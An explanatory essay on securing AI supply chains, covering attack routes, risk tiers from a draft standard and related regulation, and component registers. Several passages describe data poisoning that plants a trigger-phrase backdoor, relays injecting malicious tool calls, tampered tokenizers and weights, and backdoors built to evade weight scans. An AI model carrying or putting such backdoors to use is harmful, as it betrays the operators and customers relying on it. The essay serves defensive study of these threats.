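# Risk-tiered supply chain controls for AI systems: from listing dependencies to pausing releases

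## What an AI supply chain is and how it is attacked

An AI supply chain is everything from outside the team operating an AI system that goes into the system or that it runs on: data, models, software, hardware and its surrounding infrastructure, and third-party services. An attacker who tampers with any of these can affect the finished system without breaking into the company that runs it. Supply chain controls are the measures an operator takes to prevent, detect or contain such tampering. The operator is the organisation that builds or deploys the system and answers for its components. Under risk-tiered controls, the more harm a system could do, the more of this work the operator has to do. For a low-risk system, a list of the main components may be enough. As the possible harm grows, the operator also has to record who could change each component and assess the suppliers and the laws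 they are subject to. At the highest tier, it also has to be able to stop releases at short notice.

### The parts of one product

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The retailer will build very little of it. The assistant starts with a base model, a general-purpose language model that another company trained on text, much of it from the web. Training produces weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The retailer downloads the weights from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish and fetch models. Its engineers then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on past support conversations that a contractor has labelled.

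For this they need libraries, which are ready-made code for jobs such as training a model or serving it to users. The libraries come from a package registry, a public store such as Python's PyPI. An installation tool fetches a named package from the registry, along with any other packages it needs. These extra packages, called transitive dependencies, are in the system only because another component needs them, and quite possibly nobody at the retailer knows their names.

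Once live, the assistant looks up the refund policy in an index of the retailer's documents. It passes harder questions to a larger model through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. The company that runs the larger model does not release its weights. Everything else runs on a rented cloud service, probably on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists the components of a similar product, a meeting summariser. The list includes the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and the documents the system retrieves while it runs, both of which are easy to leave out.

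The retailer has two basic tools for checking a download. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Either tool lets the retailer confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the file is sound.

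Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack and measured it. They listed the jobs for which an AI system needs software, had a language model suggest open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog, documented its use in production. The resulting 48 projects, each fixed at a released version, cover every job on the list. They contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Transitive dependencies bring the count to 11,508 packages and the total to about 392 million lines, nearly five times as many as in the 48 projects alone.

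The stack is a composite, and a retailer that trains no base model would run only part of it. The count also omits transitive dependencies for C and C++ code, which Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow, and components that a program uses only when it runs, such as drivers for the chips. No team is going to read the whole stack, so an operator has to single out its material dependencies, the components whose compromise could cause real harm through the system. Many operators cannot yet do this. The innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC surveyed people attending a workshop for their *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and 78% of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered, but they came largely from security, finance, technology and government, where one would expect better than average knowledge.

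### Routes of attack

The attack that shaped software practice was a malicious update to Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texas company SolarWinds and widely used by US government agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service had breached the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers first inserted test code into Orion. From February 2020 they put a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, into a file that SolarWinds then shipped in its regular updates between late March and early June. The file stayed inactive on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then gathered information and, in some cases, contacted the attackers' servers. The attackers then decided whom to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers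 could have received a compromised update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The customers had installed genuine updates from the vendor. Checking where the updates came from would not have helped, because a compromised build pipeline can produce malicious code with valid signatures, as Cesarano and Monperrus note. The attack helped prompt a US executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. Defences against this kind of attack now centre on attestations, which are signed statements about how, where or by whom a component was made. They let a buyer check how a release was made as well as who published it.

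An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can skip the vendor's build and upload a release directly. In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for reaching many companies' models through one interface, using a key that LiteLLM had exposed and failed to revoke. The release was downloaded about 49,000 times, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Attackers can also upload malicious packages without a stolen credential. In 2022 they uploaded to PyPI a package called "torchtriton", which imitated a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch and stole data from the machines of people who installed it.

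Attackers can also work further upstream by poisoning the training data. Suppose somebody at the labelling contractor adds a few hundred invented conversations in which an odd phrase from the customer always leads to an approved refund. The fine-tuned assistant behaves normally until a customer types the phrase. This too is a backdoor, triggered by the phrase, even though the system contains no malicious code. Poisoning a base model does not require getting inside any company. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) warns that it can be enough to put content on web pages that a crawler will later collect. One experiment put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60.

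Weights can also change after training. They are stored between training, fine-tuning and deployment, often under a different team at each stage, and an insider with write access can alter the numbers or swap the file. An outsider can fine-tune a copy of a well-known model and publish it on a hub under a similar name. Comparing a file's hash with the original publisher's exposes a swap, but doesn't help someone who has mistaken the imitator for the publisher. A cruder attack leaves the weights alone and hides ordinary malicious code in the model file, which runs when somebody loads it. In February 2024, researchers reported roughly a hundred such models on Hugging Face. File formats that hold only numbers prevent this attack, but they don't protect against altered weights.

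Customers who use a model through a remote service have no file to check. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount. A relay can read and change whatever passes through it. For at least one model, answers differed detectably from the official ones at 7 of the 10 low-price relays and at 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. The sample was small and not random, the difference between the price groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and the method cannot identify which model answered. Four relays returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to take some action, although the customer had switched these off, but none did so in a second round of tests.

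Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, but they tested only simple, standalone requests with nothing to steal. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a larger measurement of 428 such services, which found 9 that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that misused credentials passing through them. A service can also change without an attacker. On one benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and its customers had no public changelog to consult.

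### What AI adds to ordinary software

Most of these routes also exist for ordinary software, but model weights are harder to inspect than source code. A reviewer reading source code can in principle find the line that sends data to a strange address, but weights have no such line to find. Testing the model from outside finds a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger, which the defender does not know.

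Recent work has found ways to detect some backdoors from a model's weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared a small model's weights before and after fine-tuning and used a script to list the words and word fragments that the change affected most. A language model then compared this one-page list with a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and only 7 of 320 clean ones. But it found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on sets of weights that are a common and cheap way to fine-tune. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, but in 0 of 16 where the attacker had arranged the training to evade the scan. Evasion had no drawback for the attacker, so a competent one will plan for it. The main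 tests in both papers used models with a few hundred million weights. In a small first check on a model with about a billion, Bulut's method caught all 9 backdoored versions and flagged none of 27 clean ones. Leading commercial models are far larger.

If inspection fails, developers can check ordinary software with a reproducible build. The same source code, compiled in the same environment, should give an identical file, so a different hash reveals tampering. Retraining a model normally does not give identical weights, because computers round the result of nearly every addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parallel pieces and may combine them in a different order each time, and the differences compound over the steps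 of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes training runs that shared a starting model, a random seed and the same settings but ended with different weights. An attacker who controls a training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with a valid attestation, and a rerun that gives different weights would not prove tampering, because an honest rerun would differ too.

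AI training can be made reproducible, although Cesarano and Monperrus call it "inherently non-reproducible". The US Software Engineering Institute considers the problem overstated, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), because careful control of random seeds and parallel execution can make training repeatable on a given platform. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, made their training software deterministic from end to end. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) also made results match across different kinds of hardware by fixing the order of every sum and of the training data. They released a model of 1.61 billion parameters with its full pretraining dataset and the weights saved at every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary machine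 and compare the result bit for bit, and many auditors together can check the whole run.

In practice, though, the pessimistic view holds for nearly every model an operator can obtain today. Suppliers seldom publish the training data, and few customers could afford to rerun the training. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the training followed the declared recipe on the declared data, so if that data was poisoned, the rerun reproduces the backdoor.

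Cesarano and Monperrus use the term verifiability for this missing ability to confirm that a component is what its producer claims, and they find three other properties lacking. The first, versioning, is the ability to lock a whole system to a set of versions that work together and to return to that set later. The retailer's document index works only with the model that built it, but no package list records that link, so an engineer can update the model and keep serving a stale index with no error message. The second, observability, is the ability to detect a change in behaviour and attribute it to a component. If the retailer rebuilds the index, tightens a content filter and edits the system prompt within the same fortnight, and the answers then get worse, its dashboards will show normal speed and error rates but won't show which change was responsible.

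Traceability is the ability to list everything a component came from and everything made from it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that had gone into training image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They recommended that developers withdraw the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no software linked the dataset to what had been built from it. AI bills of materials, the machine-readable component lists now in development, mostly describe components separately without connecting them.

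## Risk tiers and how a system is assigned to one

A risk tier is a class of systems grouped by the harm they could do. Each tier has a set of controls fixed in advance, which gives an operator with several systems a rule for dividing its effort among them. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* that tiers make a company define which risks are unacceptable and commit to a response before those risks arise.

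### The four tiers

*Supply Chain Integrity and Provenance for AI and Quantum Systems*, a draft standard on the public website AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards, sets out four risk tiers for supply chains. The draft is at version 0.1 and has no legal force. It names no author, but a consultancy called Resilient Consulting Solutions presents the website's library of standards as its own. According to its *Team* page, the consultancy's founder, Joshua Adams, leads its work on responsible AI and quantum computing. Nobody appears to have adopted the draft. The website's *Pathway to Formal Adoption and Institutional Integration* disclaims any authority, treats pilots and submissions to standards bodies as future work, and names no organisation that uses the text. The draft is useful because it covers a whole sequence of supply chain controls in a few pages, but reasons for following that sequence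 have to come from elsewhere.

A component register is the maintained inventory of a system's material dependencies. A component's provenance is its documented origin, ownership, versions and transformations. A custody record shows who could change a component, who did, when, and with whose approval. A black-box component is one whose supplier will not or cannot give the information an operator needs to judge its risk. A compensating control is a safeguard used in place of a required one the operator cannot implement.

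A companion page, *Risk Classification (Tier 0–3)*, defines the tiers, and the *Certification and Labeling Scheme for Ethical AI and Quantum Systems* sets out who should check the evidence at each tier.

| Tier | Typical systems | Supply chain controls it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: research or educational | Experiments and teaching, with no high-impact decisions in the real world | A list of core dependencies; basic provenance and integrity practices before any release of high-risk material | The operator |
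| 1: low-risk commercial | Products whose errors do little harm and are easy to undo | A component register with basic provenance; integrity checks on distributed files; an assessment of suppliers | The operator or its internal auditors |
| 2: high-impact societal | Systems that influence decisions on health, employment, education, housing, finance or public services | Custody records; supplier assessments repeated periodically and after incidents; a plan for supply chain incidents; an account of jurisdictional risk | Internal auditors, preferably with some independent review |
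| 3: critical or existential | Systems that could do catastrophic, irreversible or systemic harm | The strongest assurance; black-box components only with exceptional justification and compensating controls; where a compromise could be systemic, readiness to pause | An independent auditor |

Each tier includes the controls of the tiers below it. The draft is not always consistent. For example, the classification page requires an independent audit before a Tier 3 system is deployed, but one clause of the certification scheme only recommends it.

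The draft's order of controls has a precedent in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which assigns controls to systems of low, moderate and high impact. In Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue*, a component inventory applies at every level, formal change control starts at moderate, and penetration testing applies only at high. But NIST also requires operators at every level to restrict who may make changes, whereas the draft doesn't require a record of who could make them until Tier 2. NIST's order seems better here, since limiting write access takes little effort.

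### Placing a system on the ladder

The operator assigns the tier and records its reasons. The record has to cover six points: whether the system takes part in high-impact decisions, how many people it affects and where, whether anyone can undo the harm and how fast, how far the system acts without human authority, how sensitive its data is, and how someone could credibly misuse it. If the answers point to different tiers, the operator takes the highest plausible one, unless a documented mitigation brings the risk below it. Operators of Tier 2 and Tier 3 systems repeat the assessment at least once a year. An incident or a change in capability or scale should also prompt a review.

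The retailer's customer assistant fits Tier 1 because somebody loses some time or a refund when it gives a wrong answer, and staff can correct the mistake within days. If the retailer then lets the assistant approve purchases on credit, the assistant moves to Tier 2, even though none of its components has changed, because decisions about finance count as high-impact under the draft's *Definitions and Terminology*.

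The line between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is harder to draw. Tier 3 covers irreversible harm, which includes death, so the rule of taking the highest plausible tier seems to put most medical software there. But the certification scheme's sample wording places hospital triage support at Tier 2. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether staff can interrupt the harm. A nurse who sees a triage ranking can overrule it. But a system that directly adjusts infusion pumps in forty hospitals, with nobody confirming the dose, belongs in Tier 3 because a malicious update could injure many patients before anyone noticed a pattern.

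The draft's exception for mitigations needs a limit. An operator could cite its custody records as a mitigation, argue its system down to Tier 1, and then stop keeping them because Tier 1 does not require them. Only changes to what the system can do, such as a cap on refunds or a nurse's approval before each dose, should lower its tier.

Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. The draft's tiers are based mostly on severity. Severity is probably the better starting point for supply chain attacks, because attackers choose their targets, and past frequencies are a poor guide to whether a particular library will be attacked. Caputo and colleagues themselves recommend using scenarios when a numerical estimate would have unacceptably large error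 bars.

### Levels that grade something else

Other schemes also use numbered levels or classes, so they are easy to confuse. Some grade systems by possible harm, as the draft does. Others grade them by the strongest attacker a system could resist, or by the evidence about how its software was built.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by their risk of harm. It bans nine practices, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the large remainder have none. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or because its use is on a list that includes CV sorting and credit scoring. Providers classify their own systems according to the purpose for which they offer them, under the supervision of national authorities.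 Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that promotes high-risk uses in its marketing cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

A system's legal class can change while the harm it can cause stays the same. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI system fails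 to brake for a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The amendment did not make that forklift any less dangerous, but an operator that copied its tiers from the statute would have moved it to a lower tier.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software, classifies products rather than uses. Most fall into a default class, whose makers assess their own products, according to *Product classification*. Above it are two classes of "important" products. Class I includes browsers, password managers and operating systems, according to the European Union's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024). Makers of class I products can avoid outside assessment by following recognised standards or a certification scheme, but class II products always need it, according to a WTO trade notification. At the top are "critical" products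 such as smartcards, which need a European security certificate where a scheme exists, according to the law firm CMS. A product's class depends on its core function, not on every component, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. An accounting program that contains a password manager therefore stays in the default class.

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels based on the type of attacker. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can probably stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 the ordinary operations of the leading state agencies. SL5 is for those agencies' top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with security staff from AI companies, compares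 such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades evidence about a build. At build level 1, a package comes with a description of how its producer built it. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs that description. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing keys. The level applies only to the package itself, so a level 3 package can contain a library with no build evidence.

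The infusion pump system can get a different grade on each scale. Its possible harm puts it in Tier 3, which is a reason to want strong defences, while its SLSA and RAND levels describe the defences already in place. Suppose its vendor builds the software on a hardened service and earns SLSA build level 3, the top of that track. Suppose the hospitals' small security teams could stop an opportunistic intruder but not an organised gang, which would be SL2 on RAND's scale. SL2 is far too weak for this system, but an administrator who hears "level 3" from the vendor might mistakenly conclude that the vendor has met the needs of a Tier 3 system. Moving to a better build service would not lower the tier, because a wrong dose would be just as harmful.

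### The case for asking less of low-risk systems

The draft's *Founders' Commentary and Interpretive Notes (Non-Normative)* argues for tiers in a sentence or two: one set of controls for everybody would be too weak for high-risk uses or too heavy for low-risk ones. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Systems differ in the harm they can do.
2. Controls cost money and time.
3. An operator can know a system's tier before it has to choose the controls.
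4. A component matters as much as the system that uses it.

If all four hold, an operator should spend most of its effort on the components of its most dangerous systems.

A system's tier should reflect the harm possible through everything it can reach, because an attacker can use a harmless system to reach a dangerous one. The retailer's assistant does little damage through its answers, but if it holds a key to the payment system, whoever controls the assistant can reach the payments too, so it belongs in a higher tier. Small harms that add up across many systems are harder to address. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while discussion tends to look at one company's process at a time. A library in 100,000 Tier 1 systems may matter more than one in a single Tier 3 system, but no operator could tell this from its own register. Tiering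 does not solve this problem, so somebody with a view across many operators has to look for such components separately.

The available cost figure is the European Commission's estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems, which Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. An operator with twenty such systems would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000, only part of it for supply chain work. Software can now produce component lists and check hashes almost for free, so these controls belong in the lowest tier, with no one exempt. But people still have to assess suppliers, approve changes and carry out audits, and their time does not get cheaper in the same way. The strictest controls also slow the work. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, would disconnect the whole network used to develop the most sensitive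 models from the outside world.

The premise that an operator can know the tier in advance is the weakest of the four. Even the regulator has found classification hard. The European Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, but published a draft on 19 May. General-purpose models are even harder to classify, because the same weights can be used in a game or a clinic. Caputo and colleagues note that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. They propose classifying repeatedly, from before training until after deployment, and the draft's regular reviews follow the same idea.

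Repeated classification works only if the operator can add the missing controls later, which is not always possible. An operator that kept no logs cannot reconstruct last year's custody record. Secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to put in place, which is why Thiergart and colleagues start with the requirements that have the longest lead times. An operator that expects a system to move to a higher tier should therefore prioritise the controls it could not add afterwards. Keeping change logs from the first day at Tier 1 takes little effort, whereas a supplier assessment can usually wait until the system changes tier.

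The Cyber Resilience Act classifies a password manager as an important product whoever uses it, which seems to contradict the last premise, that a component matters as much as the system that uses it. But the maker of a password manager cannot know all its customers, and nearly all of them will trust it with their secrets, so the product's function is a reasonable basis for classifying it when its uses are unknown. An operator knows how it uses a component and can judge the component's importance more accurately. A general-purpose library's function doesn't show how important it is, and the maintainers' own opinion of its importance may be badly wrong.

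### A free library in a Tier 3 system

Suppose the infusion pump system relies on a small free library that converts units of measurement. Two volunteers wrote it for a physics course and maintain it in their spare time. The volunteers would put it in Tier 0, but a release that sometimes mistook micrograms for milligrams could multiply a dose by a thousand.

The volunteers are right about their own use, but that doesn't change the hospitals' obligations, because the draft's *Scope and Non-Scope* makes operators and deployers responsible even when somebody else developed the system. Under the same section, research work also moves to a higher tier if its release materially increases "operational exposure". A broad reading of that clause would give two volunteers Tier 3 duties because a stranger installed their library. The clause makes sense only for releases that are risky in themselves,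 such as a model with dangerous capabilities.

The pump system's operator has to treat the library as a Tier 3 component. The operator can do much of the work without the volunteers, because the source code is public and short. It pins one exact version, reviews the code, builds the library from the reviewed source, and stores its own copy. New releases go through the same review before they reach a pump. An attacker who steals a volunteer's publishing key can still publish a malicious release, but the pumps won't install it automatically.

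The draft does not state how tiers pass from systems to components. The obvious rule is that a component takes the highest tier of any system it can harm. In symbols, if T(s) is the tier of system s, then

T(component) = max T(s), taken over every system s that the component can harm.

Applied to the whole world, this rule makes the ladder useless. Some Tier 3 system somewhere probably uses almost every popular library, so almost every popular library would be Tier 3 for everyone, including the physics students. Within a single organisation the result is milder but similar. Take an operator with 50 systems, 2 of them in Tier 3, and a library that occurs in k of the 50, chosen at random. The chance that the library is in at least one of the two Tier 3 systems is

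1 − (50 − k)(49 − k) / (50 × 49).

This comes to 19% for a library in 5 systems, 64% for one in 20, and 91% for one in 35. Real libraries do not spread at random, but the common ones get the top tier fastest, and they also have the most copies to maintain.

Rating each use separately solves much of the problem. The draft already calls for a register "for each system and deployment context", so the copy of the library in the pumps can be Tier 3 while the copy in the hospital canteen's menu planner stays in Tier 1. An operator may still prefer to review the library once, to the higher standard, and use the result for both.

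Rating packages separately does not help inside the pump system. In Python, the language of much AI software, any package a program loads runs with all the program's permissions and can alter any other package's data, so a package that draws charts can change a dose. If the vendor had built the system on something like the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, with all of it in one program, the rule would put all 11,508 packages in Tier 3. An operator that tried to review them would probably give the unit converter the same few minutes as the chart package.

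Isolation shortens the list by reducing what a component can harm. The vendor could move the charts and reports to a separate machine that receives a copy of the data but cannot send anything back to the pumps, so a failure there would not change the doses. The charts might still mislead a doctor or leak patients' records, so that machine belongs in Tier 2 rather than the lowest tier. The unit converter has to stay closer to the pumps, but it can run as its own process, with no network access and no permission to read anything except the number it receives. A separate check then rejects any dose outside the safe range for the drug. These limits greatly reduce the worst harm a compromised converter could do, but it keeps a high tier because it could still return a wrong dose within that range, or no dose at all.

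Thiergart and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. They place the systems with direct access to the most sensitive model weights in "weight enclaves", which contain only the software they need and run only signed code that has passed testing. Research experiments run under looser rules on the wider protected network outside the enclaves. A physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each enclave makes the weights hard to copy out even if other defences fail.

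Isolation has drawbacks. The operating system, or whatever else enforces the separation, becomes a Tier 3 component, because its failure would remove the barrier. A package that is harmless in its sandbox may have run code on the build server when it was installed, and that code could have altered everything else. Isolation also does little for a component whose output is the decision itself. If a model that recommends doses has been poisoned, its harmful recommendations pass through the intended output channel. Range checks catch gross errors but miss a dose that is plausible in general and wrong for the particular patient. The model therefore keeps the system's tier, however well the vendor has isolated it. The draft only recommends isolation, as one item in planning for a supplier's failure. Isolation should be more central, because without it the highest tier contains too many components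 for anyone to examine properly.

### Who pays for the added assurance

The vendor and the hospitals should pay for reviewing the unit converter, because they chose the library, benefit from it and know what a wrong dose would do. The volunteers earn nothing from the hospitals and may not know the hospitals use their code. The draft's rule that obligations fall on operators and deployers supports this division. For commercial products, so does the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including free ones.

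The vendor should normally pay for assurance of the components it selected, and it will recover the cost in its price. This is also cheaper than forty separate reviews by the hospitals. A hospital pays for what it adds or changes. For example, a hospital that bought triage software and connected it to the pumps itself would have to pay for the resulting Tier 3 controls. The AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

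The operator, which pays for the work, can review the library itself, pay the volunteers for the extra work if they want it, buy a supported version from a company that maintains free software, or write its own converter. Writing its own code may well be cheapest for a few hundred lines, but it is not feasible for a machine-learning framework. The operator cannot reasonably send the volunteers a long security questionnaire and treat their silence as a failure on their part.

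Many operators depend on the same free components, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for a review. The draft suggests shared sector registries of high-risk components as a future step. Hospitals could go further by splitting the cost of reviews and sharing the results. Each hospital would still have to confirm that it runs the reviewed version and that the review covered its own use, since a converter that is safe for printing labels may not be safe for setting doses.

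## Documenting components and where they came from

At Tier 0, the draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards requires the operator to document its system's core dependencies, but it does not define "core". For a student project, a text file listing the names and versions of the model, the dataset and the main libraries would probably be enough.

At Tier 1 the list becomes a component register, one for each system and setting. It has to cover:

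- data sources and the transformations applied to them
- model lineage, meaning the base model, the fine-tuning method and the history of updates
- software, at least down to packages or containers (a container bundles a program with everything it needs to run)
- critical hardware
- outside services, including any subcontractors that process data for them.

Each entry also needs a provenance record covering the component's origin, versions, transformations, usage rights and known weaknesses, such as a risk of poisoning.

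### Which dependencies are material

The register only has to contain material dependencies. The draft counts a dependency as material if its compromise could reasonably harm safety, security, fairness, privacy or availability "at the system's tier". That phrase is ambiguous, but it makes more sense to read it as meaning that the higher the tier, the smaller the harm needed to make a component material. If it meant harm as severe as the harm that defines the tier, a Tier 3 register could leave out a component that could only leak patients' records, even though a Tier 2 register would have to include it.

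A workable test is to assume that an attacker fully controls the component and trace what the system would do. The component is material if harm could follow before another safeguard stopped it. By this test, every package that runs inside the retailer's assistant is material, because any of them could alter the others. Documenting them all is manageable because software can list packages automatically. People have to think harder about components that package managers don't track.

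The **tokenizer** is a material component. This file cuts text into numbered pieces for the model and turns the model's numbers back into text. If an attacker swapped the entries for "approved" and "declined", the model could reach the right decision about a refund, but the customer would read the opposite. The weights would still match their published hash. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also lists tokenizer manipulation as a way to plant a hidden trigger.

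The **prompt template** wraps each customer's message in markers that separate it from the standing instructions, and it often contains instructions of its own. It usually comes with the model's files. Anyone who can edit it can add a sentence to every conversation, so it is material too. A template that the retailer's own staff wrote also deserves an entry, though it isn't strictly a supply chain component, because a bad edit would do the same damage.

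**Evaluation dataset.** An evaluation dataset is material if it decides releases, but not if it only supplies a chart for a presentation. Suppose the retailer releases a new version whenever it scores above 95% on the test questions. An attacker who removes the questions about refunds can get a model with a refund backdoor released, even though no customer ever receives an answer from the test questions.

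Whether a monitoring service is material depends on what it receives and what relies on it. A service that stores full conversations could leak them, so it is material at any tier above the lowest. A service that receives only response times could at worst leave an outage undetected. The retailer could reasonably omit that service because customers would soon complain, but the vendor of the infusion pump system would need to include it because an undetected failure might delay a dose.

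### A register for one assistant

Suppose the retailer runs its fine-tuned model on rented servers, and its website and app reach the model through an API. Part of its register might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Support conversations | Serving library | Larger hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Alder-8B, 1.2 | Refund assistant 14 | August 2026 set | 3.4.1 | "Latest" |
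| Hash | 7be2…91 | c04d…3a | 51fa…c8 | e91b…07 | None (remote service) |
| Source | Publisher's page on a model hub | Own training run | Contractor's upload | PyPI | Supplier's API |
| Supplier | Alder | The retailer | Labelling contractor | Volunteer project | Model company |
| Licence | Open weights, commercial use allowed | Same terms as Alder-8B | Retailer's property | Apache 2.0 | Service contract |
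| Base model | None | Alder-8B, 1.2 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Undisclosed |
| Data transformations | Undisclosed | Fine-tuned on August 2026 set; weights rounded to 4 bits | Names removed, duplicates dropped, labels added | Not applicable | Undisclosed |
| Last change | 2 June | 9 September | 28 August | 30 September | Unknown |

After an incident, people first need to know whether the system is affected. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the serving library announce on 20 October that an attacker published a malicious release, 3.4.2, on 12 October. The retailer runs 3.4.1 and last changed it on 30 September, so the live system never ran the malicious release. The date is needed as well as the version number, because an engineer could have installed 3.4.2 and then gone back to 3.4.1. This register doesn't show whether engineers installed 3.4.2 on their own laptops.

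Suppose the labelling contractor discovers that an employee planted false conversations in the August set. The register links that set to version 14 of the assistant, so the retailer knows version 14 is affected and can return to version 13, if that version was trained without the August set. Checking the hash of version 14 would not have revealed the problem, because the file is exactly what the retailer's training run produced.

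If researchers report a backdoor in a popular base model, the retailer can't determine from the larger hosted model's entry whether it is affected, but the entry does show which supplier to call.

A single matching entry is enough to show that a system is affected by a vulnerability, but showing that it is unaffected takes a complete list. For this reason, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in 17 other agencies want lists to include transitive dependencies, however deep. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a recipient should be able to rule out a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component is not in the list, though nobody can maintain a list that complete by hand.

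### Bills of materials for software and for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a nested, machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. CISA's guidance sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool. One of these nine records whether the tool worked from source code before the build or from the finished program, since component data can differ between the two.

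The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. It also lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A weights file is arguably not code, so the retailer could publish a conforming SBOM that lists hundreds of packages but omits the model.

An AI bill of materials fills this gap by treating models and datasets as components with their own fields and links. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have both added ways to do this. According to *Minimum Elements*, a developer's first attempt to match CycloneDX to German government guidance, the format can list a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with an attached model card (a structured description of the model), and a training dataset as a component of type "data". SPDX 3.0 can record a model's identifiers, licence and benchmark results.

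Nathanson and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with their own list of fields for model security. The list overlapped strongly with SPDX on identity and evaluation, but little with CycloneDX. Neither format had a standard place for most of the list's security evidence, such as whether a program blocked an unsafe model file. Because the list concentrates on this evidence, the comparison is a poor guide to how well either format handles ordinary facts about a model.

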